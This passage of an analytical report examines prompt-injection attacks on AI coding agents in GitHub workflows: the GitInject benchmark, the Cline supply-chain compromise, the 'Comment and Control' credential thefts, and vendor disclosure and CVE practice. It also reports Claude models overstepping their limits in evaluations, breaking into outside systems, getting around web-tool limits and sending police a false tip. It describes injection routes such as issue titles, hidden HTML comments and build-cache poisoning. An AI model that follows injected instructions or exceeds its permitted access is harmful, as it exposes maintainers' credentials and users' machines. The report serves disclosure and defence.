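The misses came from the runner rather than from the models. When a workflow starts, a standard step copies the repository onto the runner. That step also saves the workflow's GitHub token in the copy's settings, unless the project turns the feature off. An attacker can inject an instruction to look up this setting and post the result. On GitHub, the agent finds a live token. The simulator hasn't run the copying step, so the agent finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack, even though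 the model obeyed the attacker there too.

Simulators can also report dangers that don't exist. Two of the ten tasks asked the agent to print a token from its environment or send data to an outside server. In the real workflows, the sandbox had removed the token and blocked the connection, but a simulator without a sandbox has nothing to stop either attack.

Six of the ten tasks depended on something that exists only on a live runner, so the suite leaned heavily towards cases that simulators handle badly, and its miss rates of 70 and 100 percent don't apply to attacks in general. Isbarov and colleagues say that the benchmarks were not designed for automated repository jobs, and that the gap comes from the setting rather than from a fault in the benchmarks. AgentDojo, for example, imitates a set of everyday applications. Still, the result gives a vendor good reason not to dismiss a report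 just because the attack fails in a simulator.

How a simulator scores attacks also matters. In the offline replay of 43 real attacks described earlier, Nakibly and Babo counted the actions that a model asked for, whether or not those actions would have achieved anything. That method would have caught the token attack, since the model did ask for the token. But it measures only whether the model obeys, so a maintainer can't learn from it whether obeying would have done any harm in a particular workflow.

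GitInject has its own offline mode, which rebuilds the prompt that a workflow would send and passes it straight to the model. Each attempt takes under five seconds. The experimenters used this mode to refine the wording of an attack, then confirmed the result on GitHub. This approach seems sensible, as long as nobody discards an attack just because it failed offline.

### Reporting the results and releasing the payloads

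Isbarov and colleagues reported the confirmed flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with suggested defences and full instructions for reproducing the flaws. They did not separately report two attacks that belonged to a class already described in public. After the agreed disclosure period ended, they released GitInject with its attack scenarios, including working payloads.

The GitInject paper defends the release by arguing that the underlying weakness is not obscure, that anyone can find vulnerable configurations in public repositories, and that maintainers can easily apply defences today. As with Aikido's disclosure, these reasons support publishing the analysis more than they support publishing the payloads. GitInject keeps the payload separate from the rest of the scenario, so the release could have included the scenarios with the payloads left blank.

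One of their own experiments provides a better defence of publishing the payloads. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote two of them ten times each, keeping the aim but changing the phrasing and the surrounding text. All 20 versions worked when delivered in an instruction file to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If almost any wording works, keeping one wording secret protects very little. The experiment covered only one workflow and one model, and each version ran once, so it doesn't settle the matter for other attacks. But for the instruction-file attacks, publishing the payloads probably gave attackers little that they could not have written themselves.

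The payloads are also useful after disclosure. When vendors change their products or models, a project can rerun the scenarios to see whether a fix works in its own configuration. Overall, the release looks defensible, though the case is much stronger for the instruction-file attacks than for any whose success depends on careful wording.

### What five runs can establish

One successful run shows that an attack can work but gives little information about how often it works. Repeating the attack narrows the range of plausible success rates. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of five successes in five runs is *p*⁵. That is about 0.05, or one in 20, when *p* is 0.55, and smaller when *p* is lower. Five successes in five runs therefore support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least about 55 percent.

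The same reasoning works for failures. The chance of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to one in 20 when *p* is about 0.45. A vendor whose staff try an attack five times without success can therefore rule out, at the same confidence, only a success rate above about 45 percent. Isbarov and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of 43 percent because they used a two-sided interval calculated by another method.

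A possible success rate of 45 percent is very high for a security flaw. An attack that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row 59 percent of the time. More runs lower the upper limit, but slowly. Ten straight failures bring it down to about 26 percent, and 20 bring it to about 14 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes 59 straight failures, or an hour or two of consecutive tests at GitInject's speed. A large vendor can easily do this for a serious report.

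A different calculation is more useful when a vendor replies that it cannot reproduce a report. Suppose the researcher saw five successes in five runs and the vendor saw five failures in five. If both were testing the same thing, with the same success rate *p*, the chance of this split would be *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵, which is at most one in 1,024 (when *p* is one half). The two sides were therefore almost certainly testing different things. If each side had made only one attempt, they could have disagreed this way by chance as often as one time in four, so the result would be almost no evidence that their tests differed.

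The results may differ because the vendor used another model or a newer release. Microsoft's attack, for example, would have failed on version 2.1.128. The platform can also matter. An attempt to steal a token through a pull request's description failed in every run on GitHub and its rival GitLab, but succeeded in every run on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Sometimes a vendor's failure to reproduce an attack is the correct result. Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest attacks, one of which targeted a workflow where an agent repairs failed builds. A pull request would add a test whose error message contained instructions, and the agent would read them in the log. When they opened the pull request from the repository owner's account, the attack worked five times out of five. The agent moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed, so projects relying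 on that label would have received the unreviewed code.

They then tried the attack from an outsider's fork, and the workflow never started because it checks for information that GitHub leaves out when the event comes from a fork. Only somebody who could already push code to the repository could have carried out the attack, so they dropped it. A researcher who had tested only as the owner could have reported five successes out of five and a severe outcome, and still have been wrong about the danger from strangers. More runs from the same account would not have exposed the mistake.

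So a count of successes is useful only with a description of the conditions. Researchers should report the model, the version of the action, the workflow file, the account that triggered the run, and the number of attempts, including failures. Some vendors' written rules require a reproducible demonstration, which is another reason to record these details. A vendor that rejects a report should give the same details about its own attempt. Without them, "cannot reproduce" might mean that the flaw is absent, that it has already been fixed, or that the vendor tried once with the wrong model.

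### Keeping the test inside the laboratory

Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created, with their own keys and at their own expense. They used measured runs to estimate what a flood of enormous pull requests would cost, and did not send one. They also did not test whether an attacker could get a project's model key suspended by sending banned material through the agent, because a reliable test would have required content that is illegal to create or send in most places.

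These precautions limit the damage an attack can do, but they are less effective at preventing an agent from straying outside the test on its own, which happened several times at Anthropic in 2026. Those were not prompt-injection tests, but the same problem can occur in any laboratory that has a capable agent and a live connection.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As a result, attacks that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real organisations.

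Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth case, which dated from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring, but the seven-month delay suggests that checking records afterwards is not a reliable way to catch such cases promptly.

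Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes milder behaviour on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

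Two of the cases involved mistakes that a laboratory for repository agents could easily repeat. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. The test environment should have blocked the real site, so that a broken copy would end the test.

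In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the 18 July submission on 28 September, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

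Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. The cutoff will last until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

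Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked all of the October cases when the company retested them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. The internet cutoff is more dependable because it works even when nobody has foreseen what the model will do.

A laboratory like GitInject's cannot cut the connection completely, because the workflow has to reach GitHub and the model's provider. It can allow only those addresses, plus its own collection server if the test involves sending data out. The GitHub token should work only in the test repository, because otherwise the agent could reach other people's projects on GitHub. Microsoft's exploratory hour called for particular care. It put an AI model on a runner with a remote session and the task of finding weaknesses, which is close to the situation in which Anthropic's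 models broke into real systems. Microsoft reports no such trouble, but the person running a test like this should watch it live, while they can still stop it, rather than rely on reading the log later.

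## Cline: a report left unanswered, then published and exploited

The security researcher Adnan Khan also kept his test away from the live project, but he ran it in public view. His target was Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. Khan reported a flaw in its repository on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. Nearly seven weeks later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised release of Cline.

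### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's action on every new issue. As Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026), the workflow let any GitHub user start the agent, inserted the issue's title into the prompt, and gave the agent a shell. Aikido described this pattern in *PromptPwnd*.

An attacker could therefore write a title that got the agent to install a software package the attacker controlled. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, so the agent would run the attacker's code without reading it first.

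Cline had limited the job's GitHub token to reading code and writing to issues, and the job's only other secret was an Anthropic API key. A maintainer who reviewed only the job's workflow file could reasonably have concluded that an attacker could do little more than run up an API bill and tamper with issues.

An attacker running code in the triage job could reach Cline's publishing credentials through the build cache, where GitHub stores files so that workflows don't have to download them each time. All workflows on a repository's default branch share this cache, even those whose files never mention it. Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version, loaded software packages from the cache and also held the credentials for publishing Cline. The attacker could fill the cache to force out the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. That night, the release job would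 load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

This became easier in November 2025, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. An attacker can now make the swap within minutes from a single run.

Whoever stole the nightly credentials could also publish regular releases to all of Cline's users on three channels. Two of them, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, carry Cline's editor extension and tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. The third, the npm registry, distributes Cline's command-line program and ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and regular versions.

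### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan filed a private report through GitHub on 1 January and emailed Cline's listed security address the same day. He confirmed the first step of the attack on a mirror of the repository, using his own API key. The agent ran the planted code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The result is still striking because the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to fool in the public competition described earlier. Coding agents routinely install missing tools, so the request may not have looked like an attack.

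On 8 January, after another researcher had tried to raise the matter with Cline's team on Discord, Khan emailed one of Cline's developers. On 18 January he messaged the chief executive on X. Neither replied. On 7 February he wrote to the security address again and received a ticket number. He published two days later.

Meanwhile, Khan had been checking the public logs of Cline's workflows for signs of an attack. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way, with a routine clean-up step ending without any output. Khan recognised this as a trace of Cacheract, a tool he had written and released to demonstrate attacks on the cache. He concluded that someone had tampered with Cline's cache, perhaps using his tool, but he couldn't tell whether it was another researcher or a criminal.

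Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the publication and began replacing its credentials, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). In a reply to Khan the next day, Cline said that its rule requiring a maintainer to approve production releases had helped to reduce the exposure. That rule offered little protection against this attack, because someone who holds a publishing token can send a release straight to the registry without using Cline's release workflow.

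### The token that stayed valid

Because its credentials might have been stolen, Cline had to rotate them, which means revoking the old ones and issuing new ones. It did this successfully for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX on 9 February. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens but didn't cover the exposed one.

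On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed the claim on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token and had found no unauthorised releases. Cline also admitted that its response time to his original report was "unacceptable".

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was that installing 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands on the user's computer.

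The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, as Likhith (2026) describes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. The release had come from a user account rather than Cline's automated pipeline, and it lacked the usual cryptographic record of where it was built. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the altered one seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared. The same day, Cline told Khan he had been right about the credentials.

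Some later accounts get the token rotation wrong. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, an article by grith, a company preparing to sell a security product for coding agents, reports that Cline discovered its mistake on 11 February and replaced the tokens again. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also reports a second rotation on that date. If there was one, it missed the npm token, which still worked on 17 February.

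Trying the old token to see whether npm refused it would have been the surest check. Cline now requires staff to verify a rotation by testing the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

npm offers trusted publishing, which lets a named workflow release packages by proving its identity with a short-lived credential. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found from the registry's records that Cline had turned this on but apparently had not turned off publishing with older, long-lived tokens. If it had, the stolen token could not have published anything, even though nobody had revoked it. This seems a better safeguard than revoking tokens, because it doesn't depend on a team finding the right one during an emergency.

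### Did the attacker copy Khan's test?

Many reports state that the attacker found the method in Khan's public test repository, but Cline's own documents do not establish this. Rizwan credits Khan with discovering the flaw and attributes the altered release to "a third party", but does not mention the test repository. Cline's security advisory, which OSV reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers only the release and does not explain how anyone got the token.

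The claim comes from Khan and another security researcher, Michael Bargury. In an update to his post, which Briefly excerpts in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that he had never tested on Cline's own repository, and that a different actor had found his proof of concept on the test repository and used it against Cline.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury reconstructed the events using a public archive of GitHub activity and Raptor, an AI investigation tool. Khan's mirror was public, so anyone could read the test issues he opened there on 2 January. On 26 January an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", began trying similar techniques. Early on 28 January it forked Cline's repository, and 12 minutes later it opened an issue on the live project with a prompt injection in the title. About five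 minutes after that, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan published his post 12 days later.

The title of that issue named the same invented software package as Khan's test issues, which is the best evidence of copying. Two people are unlikely to make up the same package name independently, whereas anyone who had read *PromptPwnd* could have found the flaw itself in Cline's public workflow file. So the attacker probably used Khan's test material. It would have supplied only the first part of the attack, because Khan's test on the mirror covered hijacking the agent but not the route through the cache. For the second part, the attacker may have used Cacheract, which was already public.

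The evidence about who published the altered release is much weaker. Bargury expresses high confidence in the whole story, from the discovery of Khan's repository to the release. But the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a working record of the investigation from the day before, rates the link to Khan's repository as medium confidence and, for lack of direct evidence, the link between the account and the altered release as low. The finished article does not supply that evidence. Someone else could have bought the token, been given it, or stolen it separately.

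The transcript also shows that testing in public can lead others to mistake a researcher for an attacker. An early draft of the findings treated the attack as a controlled demonstration and attributed the attacking account to Khan with medium confidence. It also listed the address where Khan's test had collected data as a sign of the attack. Khan had to deny on X that the account was his before the findings were corrected.

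Aikido avoided both problems by using a private copy. Khan's mirror was also a separate repository, but it was public. Making it private would have hidden his test issues, but not the test code he had placed in a public fork of Cline under another account. To hide the whole test, he would have needed a private copy and a test package stored somewhere with no visible connection to Cline.

### How many machines, and what else is unknown

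Nobody has published a count of the machines that installed the altered release. Cline gave no figure in its post-mortem or advisory. The usual figure, about 4,000, is the number of downloads StepSecurity reported. The article by grith gave it as 4,000 developer machines.

The number of downloads is a poor guide to how many machines were affected, because one computer can download a package repeatedly, and automated build systems and security scanners download packages too. The total is also close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. We can therefore infer from the total that downloads continued as usual while the altered version was up, but we can infer much less about how many people ended up with OpenClaw.

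Microsoft's threat intelligence team provided some independent evidence of installations. It saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. That could mean anything from a few dozen machines to a few thousand.

Cline rated the release as low severity, and Plate agreed, calling it closer to a prank than a serious attack. Likhith was more worried, because OpenClaw can run a permanent background service with broad access to the computer. But Plate found that the altered release neither installed nor started that service. A low rating therefore seems right for the harm users suffered, but it would understate the original flaw, since an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

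It is also unknown who stole the token and when. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials but doesn't identify the run that leaked them. The tampering Khan saw makes the days around 31 January the most likely time for the theft. Whoever sent the anonymous email of 10 February may have been the thief, the publisher, both, or someone repeating what the thief had said. The email's claim about npm turned out to be true, but its claim about OpenVSX was out of date if Cline had replaced that token on 9 February, as Rizwan states.

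The motive is unclear as well. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, partly because the account had also attacked a New Relic test repository where other bug hunters seemed to be working. The choice of OpenClaw, which was harmless, fits that explanation. But a bug hunter with good intentions could have reported the stolen token instead of using it on thousands of strangers, and if the anonymous email was meant as a warning, no more careful demonstration followed it.

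### Was Khan right to publish?

One argument for publishing is that it got the workflows removed. Cline ignored at least four private approaches over 39 days, then removed them within half an hour of the post. Cline conceded to Khan that getting the flaw fixed should not have required public disclosure. GitHub's guidance also accepts publication when maintainers don't answer, although 39 days is less than the 90 that many researchers allow.

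On the other hand, Khan's post showed every reader how to attack a flaw that was still open. It included an example of a working issue title and named a tool that automates the rest. Khan could not have known that Cline would act in 30 minutes, and after five weeks of silence he had reason to expect that it would not. If the team had been asleep or on holiday, thousands of people might have read the instructions before anyone removed the workflow.

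Khan's post almost certainly did not cause the token theft, because the account "glthub-actions" had attacked 12 days earlier. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after the post. This is misleading, because Cline had removed the flaw by then, 17 February, and the person who published the release needed only a token that was already stolen. It was barely possible to steal the token after reading the post. Cline removed both the workflow and the use of the cache within 30 minutes, and before then an attacker would have had to hijack the triage agent and get altered files into a release job that ran nightly at about 2 a.m. UTC.

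The tampering also weakens the argument that Khan should have waited longer. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about a flaw, and by early February at least one attacker apparently knew about this one. If Khan had stayed silent, maintainers and users would have gone without the information while the attacker could have continued.

Khan's post probably also prevented a worse attack, because it led Cline to replace the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which were exposed in the same way as the npm token. If the thief had taken those tokens too, and Cline had failed to revoke them as it had with the npm token, the thief could have sent an altered extension to developers whose editors update it automatically.

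But the critics' underlying worry, that details of an unfixed flaw would reach an attacker, seems to have come true. The details came from Khan's test repository, not his post. For 38 days after he opened his test issues, an attacker watching his accounts could learn of the flaw from a public demonstration, but there was no public warning, so developers who used Cline had no practical way of hearing about it.

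The supporters' argument also has a gap, because the post got the flaw fixed but came too late to prevent the theft. If Khan had published in the third week of January, Cline might have fixed the flaw before "glthub-actions" arrived. This favours a shorter wait when a project doesn't respond at all, though that is easy to say in hindsight, since on 18 January Khan had no evidence that anyone else knew about the flaw.

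Before publishing in full, Khan could have opened a public issue asking for a security contact, given Cline a publication date in advance, or approached Anthropic or npm. His timeline doesn't mention any of these steps. He could also have first published a warning advising users to turn off automatic updates, and held back the example title until Cline had acted. A competent attacker could still have worked out the flaw from the workflow file, so this would have delayed an attack by hours or days at most, but in this case hours would have been enough.

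Khan was right to publish on 9 February, and if anything he waited too long. He had less reason to print the working text that day. His most damaging decision, however, was probably to leave the test repository public weeks earlier. Cline bears most of the responsibility, because it listed a security contact and then failed to read what people sent there. It has since promised a formal process with set response times.

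### What Anthropic could have done

Despite the warning in Anthropic's documentation, Cline had overridden the default that stops strangers from starting the agent. It had also given the agent shell access, so Anthropic can fairly say that Cline chose the dangerous configuration. Nothing in Cline's or Khan's accounts indicates that Cline had copied Anthropic's own issue-sorting template, which also let any user start the agent.

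A warning in the documentation works only if someone reads it. Anthropic could have prevented the action from starting when a project combined open access with a shell, unless the maintainers confirmed the combination in a separate setting. Some maintainers would have confirmed it without thinking, but others would have noticed that sorting issues doesn't require a shell. Cline might have noticed, since it now plans to limit any future automation of this kind to read-only access with no shell.

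Microsoft later tested a protection that hides secrets from the agent's commands. That alone would not have stopped the attack on Cline, because the attacker was after credentials in a different job. Anthropic would also have had to isolate the commands from the build cache. GitHub was better placed to do this, by giving jobs that strangers can start a separate cache.

Anthropic could also have looked for projects like Cline. The setting and the list of tools are in public workflow files, so searching for both would have produced a list of repositories to warn. Cline ignored messages from a researcher it didn't know, but it might have opened one from Anthropic, since it was paying for Anthropic's model.

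If Khan had contacted Anthropic and still got no response from Cline, Anthropic could also have stopped the triage agent by suspending the API key it needed to run. A vendor should be reluctant to cut off a customer on a stranger's word, and would first have to confirm the flaw and try to reach the customer itself. But the workflow file was public and Khan had a working demonstration, so Anthropic could have checked the report quickly. If Cline used that key only for triage, suspending it by mistake would only have left some issues unsorted.

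## Comment and Control: three vendors paid for reports and issued no advisory

Cline ignored Adnan Khan's report. Another security researcher, Aonan Guan, reported flaws to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three confirmed his findings and paid him, but none issued an advisory. Guan made the flaws public on 15 April 2026, about five months after Anthropic paid him.

The title of his account, *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026), plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub takes the place of those servers. The attacker puts instructions in a pull request or an issue, and the stolen credentials come back in a comment, a log or a commit.

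### One pattern in three agents

Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for security flaws in pull requests. (Microsoft and RyotaK tested a different product, Claude Code Action.) The review action pasted the pull request's title into the prompt and put no limits on the agent's tools. The agent's process also inherited all the job's environment variables, including secrets.

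Guan wrote a title with instructions for the agent to run commands and report the output. The agent found an Anthropic key and a GitHub token, and the action posted both in a comment as a "security finding". The same output went into the workflow's log, which Guan considers a stealthier route because maintainers rarely read logs.

He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action puts an issue's title, body and comments in its prompt. The researchers added text that imitated a section of trusted content, and the agent posted its own Gemini key as a public comment.

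GitHub's Copilot Agent was a harder target, with three safeguards outside the model. A filter removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, a scanner checked its commits for secrets, and a firewall limited its connections. The agent starts work when somebody assigns an issue to it. Guan's issue displayed a harmless request for debugging help and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment, so the person assigning it would see nothing odd.

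All three safeguards failed. The filter protected the shell's own environment, but the shell could still read the environments of other processes on the machine. The agent saved the credentials it found in a form the scanner did not recognise. The firewall had to let the agent push its work to GitHub, so the credentials went out in the pull request, and Guan recovered four of them.

### How the companies responded

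Guan reported the Anthropic flaw through HackerOne in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. These scores use CVSS, a standard scale on which scores from 9 to the maximum of 10 are critical.

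The dates for the other two vendors are less well documented. According to *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a post on the small blog VibecodedThis, Google's resolution came in October to November 2025 and the report to GitHub in February 2026.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as "Informative". It called the behaviour a known issue that posed no significant security risk, and said its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with code he had extracted from Copilot's program, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to keep these credentials away from the shell. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March, but still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

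| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Reported | October 2025 | By November 2025 | February 2026 |
| First known response | Asked whether the attack reached GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue |
| Published severity score | 9.4 (critical) | None | None |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
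| Known change | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added warnings to the system prompt | None; "exploring ways" to restrict access |
| Advisory or CVE by April 2026 | None | None | None |

The vendors made modest changes. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used to list the machine's processes, but Guan notes that another common command gives the same result. He told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Google added "guardrail prompts" but left the agent's tools unchanged.

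Anthropic and Google both made silent fixes. Anthropic made its change in a public repository, so an attacker who followed the repository could have worked out what to try on projects that had not updated. A maintainer who had installed the action months earlier had no particular reason to check the repository for changes.

### Who may assign a CVE

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) to issue identifiers, and many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products. Google and GitHub were already CNAs when Guan reported his findings. Anthropic became one only on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan on the news site Forkast. But that does little to explain why Anthropic issued no advisory in 2025, because the review action is open source and any open-source project on GitHub can request a CVE from a draft advisory.

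A vendor with CNA status gets the first chance to assign an identifier for its own product, but it has no veto. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, which applied from May 2025 until August 2026, if a flaw is public and the vendor declines to assign a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must have another CNA assign the identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* record a comment that a vendor that declines to write a CVE can expect someone else to write it, and can then dispute the result.

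So from 15 April anyone could have requested CVE identifiers for these flaws and forced a decision. Guan's post does not mention such a request. The vendors are more clearly responsible for the lack of identifiers in the months before publication, when almost nobody else knew about the flaws. They could also have published an advisory at any time without a CVE.

### "Only for trusted input"

Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The action's public description, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, now contains a similar warning and limits its use to trusted pull requests. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before outside contributors' workflows run.

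This defence has some support in the CVE rules. Under the version in force at the time, a CNA should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but not a well-documented or commonly understood change that a user makes to the defaults. Anthropic's example workflow uses GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, so the reviewer has no API key on a pull request from a stranger's fork and can't start. Guan acknowledges that the attack affects repositories whose maintainers have chosen to give such pull requests access to secrets, for instance through `pull_request_target`.

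However, it was Anthropic's code, rather than anyone's configuration, that set no limits on the agent's tools. The action has settings for the model, the time limit and the directories to skip, among others, but none for choosing the agent's tools. A maintainer who wanted to stop the code reviewer from running arbitrary commands would have had to modify the action itself.

Anthropic updated the security considerations section of its documentation only after Guan's report, so the current wording isn't evidence of what earlier users knew. *Anthropic Adds Automated Security Reviews to Claude Code*, a news article about the August 2025 launch, describes the action as analysing every pull request when it opens. Maintainers of an open-source project could reasonably have taken that to include pull requests from strangers, whose code most needs checking.

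Anthropic's own rating is also evidence against it. Under the CVE rules, other CNAs should normally agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. A CVSS score is not such a formal determination, but it would be odd for a supplier to score a flaw as critical and then claim that it was not a vulnerability.

A change to the documentation doesn't settle the matter either way, because CVEs identify vulnerabilities rather than fixes. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if its security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, and may exclude one that is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". A warning a vendor writes in response to a report does not make the earlier documentation consistent, and may suggest that it was inadequate.

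On balance, a CVE for Anthropic's action would have been justified under both versions of the rules, as long as the record explained that only projects exposing secrets to outsiders' pull requests were at risk. The score of 9.4 is therefore misleading as a description of the average installation. Anthropic did not break a CVE rule by staying silent, since it was not a CNA and most of the relevant provisions are recommendations.

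GitHub had used a similar defence before. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for code editors. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should mitigate it. Workspace Trust supports the defence better than a line of documentation would, because users see the question while they work. But users may trust a project enough to open it without realising that a file name can contain instructions to their assistant.

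### "A known limitation"

GitHub considered the exposure a known consequence of Copilot's design. It had no fix to offer, but under the CVE rules a CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. It is harder to decide whether a design limitation counts as a vulnerability at all.

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". GitHub's filter is good evidence of such a policy, because hiding credentials from a shell implies that the shell is not supposed to have them. The code Guan extracted, which got his report reopened, is therefore also the best argument that the flaw qualified for a CVE.

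GitHub could answer that the filter was only one imperfect layer of protection. Under the older rules, getting past a detector doesn't normally count as a vulnerability unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern. The August 2026 version extends this exception to imperfect measures against exploitation, unless the measure is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw.

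This answer works for the secret scanner, since no scanner can recognise every disguised credential. It is less convincing for the filter, which left the same credentials readable in neighbouring processes. That looks like a specific flaw that GitHub knew how to avoid, since its separate product for agentic workflows keeps the model key away from the agent. The limitation was particular to Copilot Agent's design at the time.

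A broader objection is that every language model can be misled, so a CVE for each successful prompt injection would be pointless. The CVE rules cover a similar problem, in which several products are vulnerable because they rely on the same outside functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, they all share one.

If this provision were applied to agents, a reworded attack would not get a new CVE. But a vendor can use a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection more safely by denying it access to secrets, so a product that gives the model that access could get its own CVE. The provision was probably written for libraries and technical standards, but applying it to agents is a sensible extension.

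The Next Web attributes the vendors' silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That is too generous to the vendors, because the CVE rules forbid a CNA from deciding whether to assign a CVE solely on the basis that a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning one.

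Vendors still have a lot of discretion, as OpenAI's policy shows. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers. It excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth" fixes (extra layers of protection). Under a policy like this, the flaw in Anthropic's action would seem to qualify for a CVE, unless the company classed blocking the command as an extra layer. The flaw in Copilot Agent, which GitHub hosts, probably would not. Because the vendor classifies the flaw, it largely controls whether a CVE is assigned until the flaw becomes public.

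### EchoLeak, which did get a CVE

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents, and is a different product from GitHub's Copilot Agent. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked about a related subject, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

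Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. It repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The case shows that a vendor can assign a CVE to a prompt injection in a hosted service, even though the underlying model remains vulnerable to other injections. The CVE Program has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records in which all known affected products exist only as hosted services. Microsoft owns GitHub, so two parts of the same company treated broadly similar flaws differently.

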